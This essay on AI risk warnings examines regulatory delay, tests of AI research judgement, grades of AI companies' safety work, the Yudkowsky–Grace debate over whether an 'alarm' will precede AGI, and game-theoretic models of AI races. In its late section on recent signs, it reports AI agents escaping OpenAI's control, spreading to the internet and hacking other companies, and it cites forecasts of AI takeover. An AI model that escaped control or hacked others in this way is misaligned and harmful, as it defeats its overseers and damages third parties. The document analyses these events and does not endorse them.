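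Half of the 64 months came after that agreement. At 129 days per doubling, task length grew nearly 190-fold between the political deal and the start of enforcement. Some of this delay was deliberate. Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine them for breaches, which gave both sides time to prepare. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can change that figure without a new act of parliament so that the Act can keep up with the technology.

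The date a legal power takes effect is a poor measure of when regulation starts to work. Companies may change their behaviour beforehand to avoid trouble, or carry on as before if the regulator lacks the staff to test their models or the will to fine them. Informal measures can also move faster than law. Independent experts drafted the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in about ten months, and published it before the legal duties began. Governments can also agree treaties quickly, and adopted two on nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl. Chan and colleagues argue that if AI greatly speeds up its own development, ordinary policymaking will be too slow, so governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. If a legislature has already granted the power to inspect a model, regulators can use it without waiting for a new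 law.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons were much slower. States agreed in November 2013 to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Thirteen years later, on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing rules, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Counting doublings in the length of software tasks that AI can complete would add little here, because that measure is a poor guide to drones. The 13 years also don't show how fast diplomats can draft, because the forum works by consensus and any state can block a decision. Russia and the United States have both resisted binding rules. The delay is mostly a failure of coordination, and a quicker procedure would not have removed the disagreement. The weapons were not wholly without rules in the meantime,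 since the US Defense Department had issued its own policy on them in 2012.

### Judgement

Judgement is harder to score because there is often no agreed answer to score it against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge research proposals in AI safety, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the researchers rated them from 1 to 5. They discussed their disagreements, could revise their scores, and said how confident they were. The test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals for which they held a strong preference. Another human expert would agree with an estimated 77% of these preferences. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60%, while guessing would get 50%.

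With only 92 pairs, that 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the model was clearly worse than the experts but may have been no better than chance.

Experts could also share a mistake, so agreeing with them is not the same as being right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers went on to publish in 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature up to 2025. They found the right topics but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers used. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, marked the AI proposals down most on their chances of success. They gave the lowest marks to the AI ideas that no human paper shared, so those ideas were probably not good ones that researchers had missed.

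The weakness extends beyond choosing research projects. Newsroom America reported that, in METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same update found no useful AI-designed evaluations. Mantell and Stewart wrote that Epoch AI concluded from its own tasks that models could not yet automate its work. One likely reason is that developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and that method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

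Chan and colleagues, however, cite work in which AI sometimes predicted better than people which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. An experiment gives a result within days or weeks, and developers can use it to train the next model. But it may take years to learn whether a line of safety research was worth pursuing, and a choice between two political aims may never have a result that settles it. AI is therefore likely to be most useful to governments for forecasts and technical checks, and least useful for deciding which risks are worth taking. If this pattern holds, AI will improve people's ability to build things sooner than it improves their judgement about what to build. However, judging which research is worth doing is only a small part of wisdom, and the tests did not include advising a minister.

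People haven't judged AI's progress especially well either. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast that the longest time horizon for software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance of being under about 40. A model had reached about 12 hours by early March, and the best models were at roughly a working week by November. METR had changed its tasks by then, which complicates the comparison, and this is one forecast by one specialist. But Cotra follows these measurements for a living, and a legislator who relied on a typical forecast would have prepared for weaker systems.

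### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Max Tegmark, tries to measure the competence of AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, its staff sorted public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire into 35 indicators across six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Eight outside experts then graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people.

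The top grade in the first edition, a year earlier, was a C. At 129 days per doubling, task length grew about sevenfold over that year. The comparison is weak because the institute changed its indicators between editions and a change in letter grade can't be expressed as a growth rate.

Google DeepMind objected to an earlier edition in July 2025, saying it left out some of the company's safety work. The index can only score what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive company may score worse than a careless one that publishes a lot. The institute also isn't neutral. It organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models and, in October 2025, a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Outside graders reduce that problem, but the institute still chooses them and the indicators. Secrecy is least likely to explain the low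 marks for existential safety, because a company that expects to build superintelligence and has a credible plan for controlling it would have strong reasons to publish the outline.

Grading companies one at a time also doesn't show how they would act together in a crisis. Mengesha (2026) finds in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and include little about coordinating a response when prevention fails. Nuclear and public health agencies developed shared procedures over decades, partly by learning from accidents. AI companies may have to develop theirs before the first serious accident, and each has little reason to pay for preparations that mostly benefit others.

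## The claim that no alarm will sound, and the reply that alarms are built

Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay that nobody should wait for a sign that AGI is close before preparing for its dangers, because no sign that everyone accepted would ever come. Many AI researchers then thought AGI was too distant for useful work on its dangers, and that people could start once it was closer. Yudkowsky asked how anyone would know it was closer. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that people seldom escape danger through an alarm of that kind, even in fires, and that people had to build the alarms that do exist.

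### Smoke and bells

Yudkowsky began with real fire alarms. He couldn't remember one that had turned out to mean a fire, so he thought a ringing alarm was weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who stay seated when they see smoke will leave when an alarm rings. If they stayed only because they thought a fire was unlikely, the alarm should be less likely than the smoke to make them leave.

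Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish. He relied on a 1968 experiment in which students sitting together reported smoke far less often than students sitting alone. He thought people mistake their worry about what others will think for doubt about the fire. When a fire alarm rings, everyone learns at once that leaving is acceptable.

He proposed a way to check for this with AI. Suppose you think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and this feels too uncertain to act on. Now imagine that everyone on Earth gives the same figure and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, something other than doubt about the date was holding you back, because the odds haven't changed. The exercise is useful, but it can pick up more than embarrassment, since some actions work better when others join in. A company that would pause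 only if its rivals paused too may be right that pausing alone would achieve little.

### Five reasons not to wait

Yudkowsky borrowed the first of his five reasons from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Someone who insisted on waiting should at least have a timetable for what to do and when. Yudkowsky took the lack of such a timetable for AGI as a sign that people were procrastinating.

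He also thought that inventors are poor judges of how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky claimed that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two.

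In these cases the breakthrough came earlier than experts expected, but experts also make the opposite mistake. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Errors in both directions still support Yudkowsky's narrower point, that an expert's sense of how far away a breakthrough is carries little information. The physicist Leo Szilard is a harder case for him, because Szilard did read the signs. He had thought of a nuclear chain reaction by 1933 and was trying to warn his colleagues in 1939. Yudkowsky answers that nobody else could have known in advance which of the many confident voices to believe.

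The third reason is that a breakthrough happens when the best-informed team is ready, but most people estimate its date from what they know. While Fermi's reactor was running in a squash court at the University of Chicago, a physicist outside the project had no reason to think a working reactor was any closer than before. This argument is stronger now than in 2017 because AI companies publish less. METR, for example, could estimate the speed-up at Anthropic only by working inside the company.

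AI researchers also said that AGI must be far off because their own results took months of painful work. Yudkowsky replied that leading researchers will always find their work difficult, since nobody pays them to do what a student can do in a week. But tools improve. He asked people on Twitter how long it takes before one graduate student can match a result in a week, even one the whole field struggled to achieve. The most common answer was about five years.

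Finally, he thought that most confident forecasts were not based on a model. At a conference he heard a panel of eminent researchers agree that AGI was a long way off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said that AI would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems were then scoring 50 to 60%, and within months one reached about 70%. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should have an easier two-year prediction ready. He also cited a survey in which researchers' typical estimate of the time until full automation fell from 121 years to 44 when the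 question was worded differently.

Both predictions seem to have held, the second only narrowly, since language models passed 80% on Winograd schemas in 2019. So the panel could forecast two years ahead reasonably well once somebody asked for specifics. This is slight evidence against the charge that they had no model at all, but it doesn't show that they could forecast ten years ahead.

### Smoke that people can argue away

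Yudkowsky's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He expected signs to appear, but wrote that "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". He concluded that there would be "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI", meaning that no earlier event would make it common knowledge that the time to act had come.

One cause is a selection effect, in which AI's first impressive achievements tend to be the tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Some had thought that a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue mainly showed that it didn't when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the best Go players in 2016, used more general methods, and Yudkowsky took it more seriously. But anyone could still say that Go had turned out to be easier than expected. Researchers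 couldn't prove that a victory at Go comes ten years before AGI without records of how AI developed in many other civilisations.

Yudkowsky added that prominent scientists had already said what would convince them AGI was near, and that none of it would come in time. Some were waiting until they could see how to build AGI with current tools, which would happen only at the end. Others were waiting for their work to stop feeling difficult, which would never happen. The rest wanted to see an AI that seemed clever in ways they couldn't explain, but he thought such an AI would probably already be AGI.

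Yudkowsky argued that even a clear signal might not help, because of what he called the law of continued failure. If a country is careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit password, it won't become competent after thieves publish a hundred million of the passwords. He had seen a small version of this at MIRI, where people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to a year later. This is the weakest part of the essay, because he didn't try to count how often institutions improve after a shock, and some plainly do.

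### The last roll feels like every other

A reader of the essay offered a comparison that makes its main claim easier to see. Imagine rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Call the expected number of rolls E. You always make the first roll, and 19 times out of 20 you are then back where you started, so

E = 1 + (19/20) × E

which gives E = 20. After fifty rolls without a 1, the expected wait is still 20, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. Just before the 1 comes up, a perfectly rational player expects 20 more rolls when in fact only one is left. The player can predict this mistake from the start and still can't avoid it.

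Someone who plans to start preparing once the expected wait falls below ten will therefore never start. If preparing takes five rolls, a player who begins at once has a 23% chance of seeing the 1 before finishing. Waiting ten rolls first raises that chance to 54%, and the player learns nothing by waiting.

The die is an extreme case, though, because earlier rolls carry no information about how much longer the wait will be. With a shuffled stack of 20 cards containing one ace, the expected wait starts at 10.5 draws and falls to three by the time five cards are left, so a player who watches the stack can tell that the ace is getting closer. Yudkowsky thought AGI was more like the die, and expected that after each breakthrough people still wouldn't know how many more it would take.

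### Grace's reply

Grace agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, and tentatively accepted that people take fewer precautions when others are watching. She didn't believe his account of fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rings too, and people sitting among calm actors still stay where they are. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for someone to tell them what to do. When a Woolworths store in Manchester caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant. Some customers there had wanted to finish their meals although they could see smoke and hear alarms. Grace wasn't sure how much this reluctance explains the deaths. These examples show that an alarm doesn't always stop people from worrying about what others might think, but there are too few of them to show how often alarms fail.

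The failures also create a logical problem for Yudkowsky. If people sometimes ignore alarms, no one who hears one can be certain that the others now think it reasonable to leave. Yudkowsky could settle for something weaker than common knowledge, such as everyone being fairly confident that most of the others will leave. Whether something counts as an alarm would then be a matter of degree, which is close to Grace's view.

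Grace suggested several other reasons why alarms get people out of buildings. An alarm alerts people who are asleep or too far away to notice the smoke. She guessed that this matters a great deal, though she recalled data suggesting that most people who die in fires are awake. In schools and dormitories, people leave because an authority requires it, under a rule made long before any fire, when being cautious wasn't embarrassing. Other people have already promised themselves that they will leave if the alarm rings. An alarm is also impersonal evidence, so people can point to it instead of having to defend their own sense that they smell smoke.

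All of these can work on one person at a time. With AI, a worried person can cite what a model has just done, or a survey of researchers, instead of a private hunch. Grace thinks concern usually spreads piecemeal like this. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another thinks they can, and a third goes to look. Concern can also die down, as it did when Grace and some colleagues heard a very loud bang in a foreign city. Her colleagues joked and changed the subject, while she kept worrying and quietly looked for news on her phone. She thought that worry about the ozone layer and genetic engineering had grown gradually from a few concerned scientists, without one decisive event.

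Grace also came to doubt that people are mainly hiding fear. Wearing a cape in public or correcting a professor's equation feels hard in much the same way, and neither makes anyone look timid. One explanation she considered is that walking out of a room amounts to asking the others to follow, which is humiliating if nobody does. Someone who leaves while saying "I'm just unreasonably cautious" admits to fear but no longer asks anyone to follow. The remark should make leaving harder if shame about fear is the main obstacle, and easier if the implied request is. Grace suspected it would make leaving easier, but she had no experiment to support this.

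If people invented fire alarms, they could invent one for AI too. Grace recommended choosing measurable benchmarks early, before anyone has a reason to play down the danger, and getting respected bodies to agree on what each one means. Crossing a benchmark should then require specific people to take specific actions. A company might also appoint someone like a fire warden, with the authority to stop a project. The capability thresholds that developers have since published follow some of this advice. However, a developer that stops its own project loses money, a conflict of interest that fire wardens usually don't have.

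One commenter objected that Grace had strengthened Yudkowsky's case, because if alarms exist only where somebody has built one, and nobody has built one for AGI, then people are in trouble. The commenter cited COVID-19 and Chernobyl as disasters that gradual discussion had failed to prevent. Grace had already partly conceded this, writing that the gradual process didn't look obviously up to the challenge and adding in a note that she suspected the coordinated moment to act on AI would come too late.

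### Where the two accounts differ

| | Yudkowsky (2017) | Grace (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| What holds people back | Fear of looking foolish, which they mistake for doubt | Something similar, but probably a wider reluctance to break with a group |
| Opinion before AGI | Stays much the same until very near the end | Changes by degrees, as evidence and discussion build up |
| How an alarm works | Makes it acceptable for everyone to act at once | Moves some people, in several ways and to varying degrees |
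| A strong but disputed sign | People argue it away | A few people act, which makes it easier for others |
| What to do now | Act in spite of the doubt | Weigh the evidence, and correct for the pressure to seem calm |

Yudkowsky ruled out a single moment that convinces everybody, and Grace took no position on whether one would come, so the absence of such a moment isn't evidence for one over the other. They differ on whether concern will rise noticeably before AGI, and on whether half-measures such as a respected name or a published threshold change what people do. Neither account settles whether concern that grows every year, as Grace described, would grow fast enough.

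### The alarm of April 2022

In April 2022 someone tried to sound the alarm. It was a gloomy month for people worried about AI. Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on 1 April a co-founder of MIRI announced, ostensibly as a joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Within days Google published results from PaLM, a large language model, and researchers showed language models planning tasks for robots.

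A post on the forum LessWrong, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), followed almost immediately. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supports a lot of work on AI safety. The author put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%, and called on the movement to focus on persuading AI experts to support limits on computing power. The author also asked who was able to pull the alarm, but could only guess at a name.

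One reader close to the movement's leaders replied that the post contained no plan, and feared that the community would use up its influence and achieve nothing. Another was more worried that the alarm would succeed, and that governments might rush out badly aimed bans to show they were doing everything they could. On 10 April, within days of posting, the author withdrew the call, described it as "rash and ill-conceived" and apologised, but still stood by the probabilities.

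On Yudkowsky's account, someone who sounds an early alarm will end up embarrassed. But the replies had little to do with looking frightened. Readers who shared the author's worry objected that nobody had agreed what to do when the alarm rang and that nobody clearly had the authority to ring it. Grace says people have to build this part of an alarm. The forecast was not foolish. Seven years from April 2022 is April 2029, and by late 2026 some well-informed people expected superintelligence before then.

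### What has happened to the smoke

Yudkowsky imagined that in the last years before AGI, sceptics would point out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, hundreds of millions of people had such conversations. In 2025 a paper written by an AI system passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Neither event worked as an alarm. Sceptics can now point to other gaps, such as the models' poor results on real office work and on judging research. These gaps are real, so people can still dispute the signs without being stupid or dishonest.

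Signs that people proposed in advance have worked no better as alarms. After reading Grace's essay, one blogger listed events that might serve as an alarm, including a company spending $100 billion on computing in a year and investors putting billions into brand-new AI companies. Both have more or less happened, and most people took them as business news.

But opinion has moved much more than Yudkowsky expected. He wrote that when AGI was almost complete, the heads of major AI research groups would still be publishing articles about the folly of worrying. Some prominent researchers do say such things, but the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Yudkowsky's own view of the timing has also narrowed. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), Yudkowsky among them, said that they would be uncomfortable ruling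 out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. That range is wide, but a player rolling the die could not have narrowed it.

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic moved forecasts further. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, assuming nobody slows development down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected many similar revisions. The most striking came from Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who thought AI could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz also included a section on the many sceptics. Specialists now expect a shorter wait than they did before, but they still disagree about how long it will be.

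Concern hasn't risen steadily. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and then, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, "we moved on" and began using AI for work and for planning children's parties. Grace's story of the loud bang allows for this, since a conversation can calm people as easily as worry them. But the loss of concern after the letter is a reason to doubt that concern will last until people act.

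By 16 September 2026, the first anniversary of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares had many more warning signs to describe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled that AI agents became able to do hours of programming by themselves in 2025, and that by March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at a level they compared to a nation-state's. They wrote that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI partly admitted this at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that it had been much worse than the first announcements implied. On this account, at least two months passed between the first escapes and the first admission. The delay fits Yudkowsky's point about who knows what, because for most of that time the public had little idea that anything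 was happening.

The review also contains evidence for Grace's argument. It lists praise for the book from Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, and notes that a member of Congress, Brad Sherman, held up a copy in the chamber in January. A person who worries about AI in public now has company in several political camps. Yudkowsky had also adopted the first remedy on Grace's list, which is to go first and accept the embarrassment. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening," he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

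The escaped agents acted as an alarm for some people. Mowshowitz titled *AI #179 Part 2*, a newsletter on how lawmakers reacted, "Hearing The Fire Alarm", and in September he wrote in *ai 185 preference cascade* that everyone was finally "saying the thing, out loud". A preference cascade happens when people who have hidden an opinion see others express it and then speak up themselves. This is close to the release Yudkowsky thought only a fire alarm could bring, and it came before AGI. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who, like Grace's sleeper, needed waking more than permission. Yudkowsky's arguments had frightened the writer in 2022, but the writer had since come to prefer a more moderate view of the risk. The incident made the danger feel real to the writer for the first time.

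But "everyone" meant the people Mowshowitz follows. In November the blogger Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, described a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx. Wennerberg asked why campaigners against extinction and protesters against data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. He partly blamed the way researchers talk. One at Anthropic had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%, in a tone Wennerberg compared to mentioning a hobby. Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, had surrounded his estimate of a roughly 20% chance of death, enslavement or other serious disruption within a year with dry qualifications. One laughing audience is thin evidence, and people who attend a book talk by a critic of the industry may be unusually suspicious of its warnings, but the laughter is enough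 to show that the danger is not yet common knowledge.

Some of the half-measures in Grace's account seem to work. In *Today might be my last birthday*, a campaigner who used to think governments couldn't be sane enough to intervene reported that some officials now listen because of the scientists' statement on extinction, the endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and the standing of Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer with a Nobel Prize. An official who cites a Nobel laureate doesn't have to defend a private fear, just as someone who hears a fire alarm doesn't have to defend their belief that they smell smoke. But campaigners have an interest in reporting progress, and officials who meet with them may still not pass a law.

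Others have tried committing themselves in advance. Jurkovic recommended lobbying Congress and the White House if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack happened within six months. He recommended lobbying the AI companies and the state of California at once. Naming the trigger beforehand makes it harder to let standards slip later, but severity has no agreed unit, so people could still argue about whether an incident was ten times as severe or only five.

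The same difficulty affects anyone who wants to know when to stop worrying. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) reported that a friend had compared talk about AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise for ever without getting any higher, because AGI always seems to be just around the corner. Valentine proposed that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025. But he admitted that he couldn't define "basically", and asked readers to suggest details.

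## Formal models of when a warning changes what people do

A warning can work by telling people about a danger, as they usually assume, or by changing what they expect of one another, as Yudkowsky's fire alarm does. Simple mathematical models can separate these two effects and show when neither would be enough.

### What an alarm is worth

A test for dangerous AI, like a test for a disease, can go wrong in two ways. Its hit rate is the share of dangerous models for which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe models for which it does. The base rate is the share of all models that are dangerous. Suppose a government tests 1,000 models, with a base rate of 2%, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Twenty models are dangerous, and the test catches 18 of them. It also raises an alarm for 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of the 116 alarms are real, so

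P(danger given alarm) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%.

It can still be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. If restricting a model causes a loss of 1 but prevents a loss of 100 when the model is dangerous, restriction is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. The base rate is above 1%, so a government with no test should restrict every model. The test is useful mainly because it identifies models the government can leave alone, since only 2 of the 884 that pass, or about 0.2%, are dangerous. The total loss is 1,000 if the government restricts every model, 2,000 if it restricts none, and 316 if it restricts only those that set off the alarm. The 316 is made up of 116 from the restrictions and 200 from the two dangerous models that the test missed.

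All this assumes that acting on an alarm works. If a restriction prevented only 5% of the loss, it would save less than 0.8 per alarm on average, so it would not be worth its cost of 1.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly find that a planner acting for everyone would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might give up AI that can do all human work if that risk could not be removed. The second result depends on there being a limit to how much extra wealth can improve people's lives.

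They also list experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which run from zero to almost 100%. Nobody can find the true base rate by counting past cases. After the alarm described above, someone who started at 20% should put the chance of danger at 69%. Someone who started at 0.1% should put it at 0.9%, just below the level at which acting is worthwhile. So two people who agree on how good the test is can reasonably respond to the same alarm in opposite ways.

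False alarms also reduce trust, even when the test is as good as its makers claim. The chance that the first five alarms are all false is about 43%. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the test is as good as claimed or that it is useless and goes off at random one time in ten. Five false alarms in a row should lower their confidence that it works as claimed from 50% to 32%. Mengesha adds that false alarms create pressure to relax standards, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed.

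Officials might therefore prefer a test that people believe. With a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, 55% of alarms would be correct. But the test would miss eight dangerous models instead of two, and the total cost would rise from 316 to about 822.

### Two developers

A government acting alone mainly needs to know how great the danger is. A company with a rival also has to guess what the rival will do. Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause or continue, and each gets one of these payoffs:

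| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 |

If a developer thinks its rival will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 3q on average and continuing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Pausing is therefore better when q is above one half. If both developers judge the danger correctly but each puts the other's chance of pausing at 40%, both continue and get 1, although both would get 3 if they both paused.

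Private warnings may not fix this. Suppose developers A and B separately discover that their own models are dangerous, and each will pause only if it expects the other to pause too. Even if A is fairly sure that B has found the danger, A may doubt that B knows A has found it, and so may not expect B to pause. A public warning removes this doubt by making the danger common knowledge, which can lead both developers to pause at once.

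But a warning may not change what developers do, because if each expects the other to ignore it, each is right to ignore it too. The developers also need to have agreed that this kind of warning means "pause". Mengesha proposes a registry where developers and governments would file plans in advance for specified emergencies, perhaps with bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. The triggers would have to be clear, since in experiments cooperation collapses when people are unsure where the dangerous threshold lies.

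If the payoff for continuing alone rises from 2 to 4, continuing is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, which is always 1 more than pausing. A developer will continue even if it is certain that its rival will pause, so an alarm that only changes what the two expect of each other cannot help. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had paused.

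But a warning can change the payoffs and turn one game into the other. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND imagine two countries that can each develop AGI carefully or hastily. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. A careful country with a hasty rival comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country hurries, both lose c because of the extra risk. A country that hurries while the other is careful therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

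With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. If both countries think c is 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and both hurry. If a warning convinces them that c is 3, each will be careful when it thinks the chance that the other will be careful is above two thirds. If the warning convinces them that c is 10, a chance above one fifth is enough. A more frightening warning therefore reduces the trust they need.

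*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post, gives a simpler rule. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A side that builds it alone gains W if the AI stays under control and loses D if it doesn't. Building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below W / (W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%. One reader objected that a leader might value winning far more than this, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

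Similar arithmetic applies to breaking a treaty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a 10% chance of catastrophe and a victory worth at most 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. Cheating is then worthwhile only for a country that puts its chance of winning above 1 / (0.9 × 1.5), or about 74%.

### A race that a bigger disaster doesn't slow

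Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger may not change the decision to rush. Two countries are close to deploying AGI. It is worth V, and the country that deploys it first, the leader, pays a cost I. The AGI is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe both countries lose D. The follower gets a share S of the value. The average payoffs are

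Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country rushes when leading is better than following. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether it leads or follows, so it cancels out. The country therefore rushes when V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that doesn't depend on D.

Suppose I is 8, π is 80% and the follower gets nothing. Countries then rush once V passes 10. If V is 20, the payoffs are:

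| Shared loss D | Rush | Wait | Advantage of rushing | V at which rushing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2 | −10 | 8 | 22.5 |
| 100 | −12 | −20 | 8 | 35 |
| 1,000 | −192 | −200 | 8 | 260 |

Both choices lead to an expected loss, but the loss from rushing is always 8 smaller. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which countries rush despite an expected loss. This range runs from 10 to 22.5 when D is 50, and from 10 to 260 when D is 1,000. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back can expect to survive, so each side is less willing to start a war if it would be more destructive.

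A warning can even speed up the race if each country believes it is the more careful one, though at most one can be right. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. In its view, disaster is then more likely if the rival goes first. With D at 50, the AGI value above which the country rushes falls from 10 to 3.75. If a warning then convinces it that D is 100, the threshold falls below zero, so the country would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep its rival from deploying first.

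A warning about the odds of failure has a different effect. If both countries learn that AGI is only 40% likely to be safe, the original threshold rises from 10 to 20, because they are less likely to gain anything by rushing. Tan's prediction that "warning shots" won't deter the race is about events that make the disaster look bigger. Evidence that developers can't control their own systems might slow the race more.

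One of Tan's two suggestions for changing the result is a liability that only the leader pays, so that it doesn't cancel out. If D is 50, a liability of 100 for deploying an unsafe AGI raises the threshold from 10 to 35, the point at which deployment starts to benefit the two countries taken together. Tan accepts that nobody could put up a deposit twice as large as the harm from global ruin, but a smaller one would still help. It might help more than the equations imply, because in them the leader pays only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which happens one time in five. Under Tan's proposed rule, anyone who deployed without a safety certificate would lose the deposit, and a certain loss of 20 deters as much as a one-in-five chance of losing 100.

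The other remedy is to share the gains. Guaranteeing the follower about 36% of the value also raises the threshold to 35. If the countries split the value equally, neither has any reason to be first. The guaranteed share has to increase with the size of the possible disaster, reaching about 42% when D is 100.

### Whether holding back reduces the danger

Tan compares leading with following at a single moment and assumes that if one country waits, the other deploys an equally risky system. But in the model AGI becomes safer with more research time, so both countries would gain from waiting together. The model leaves out the possibility that one country might wait because the other does.

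Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include that possibility in their model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They wrote after the heads of several AI companies had backed a joint slowdown, and asked whether companies could manage one without government enforcement. In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster is possible only while the best AI is ahead of safety research, so a leader that stops lets safety catch up. The follower also has a reason to stop once it draws level with the leader, because a disaster would end its profits too.

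The outcome depends on the rate at which disasters would strike during a race. In one example, firms race if this rate is below 0.5 per unit of time. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the first two-developer game. Above 1, racing is no longer stable. If safety research advanced at 90% of the firms' top speed instead of half, these limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because if firms see each other's progress only after a long delay, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

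Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result for two states that decide once whether to pause. They assume that pausing makes a state's AI safe and that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their formulas imply that two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, will both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above that ratio, each pauses if it expects the other to, and above about 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does.

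Roussel and colleagues argue that open letters, polls and new government institutes since 2023 show that people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. These are evidence of a trend, but they don't show that any leader has passed either limit. Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

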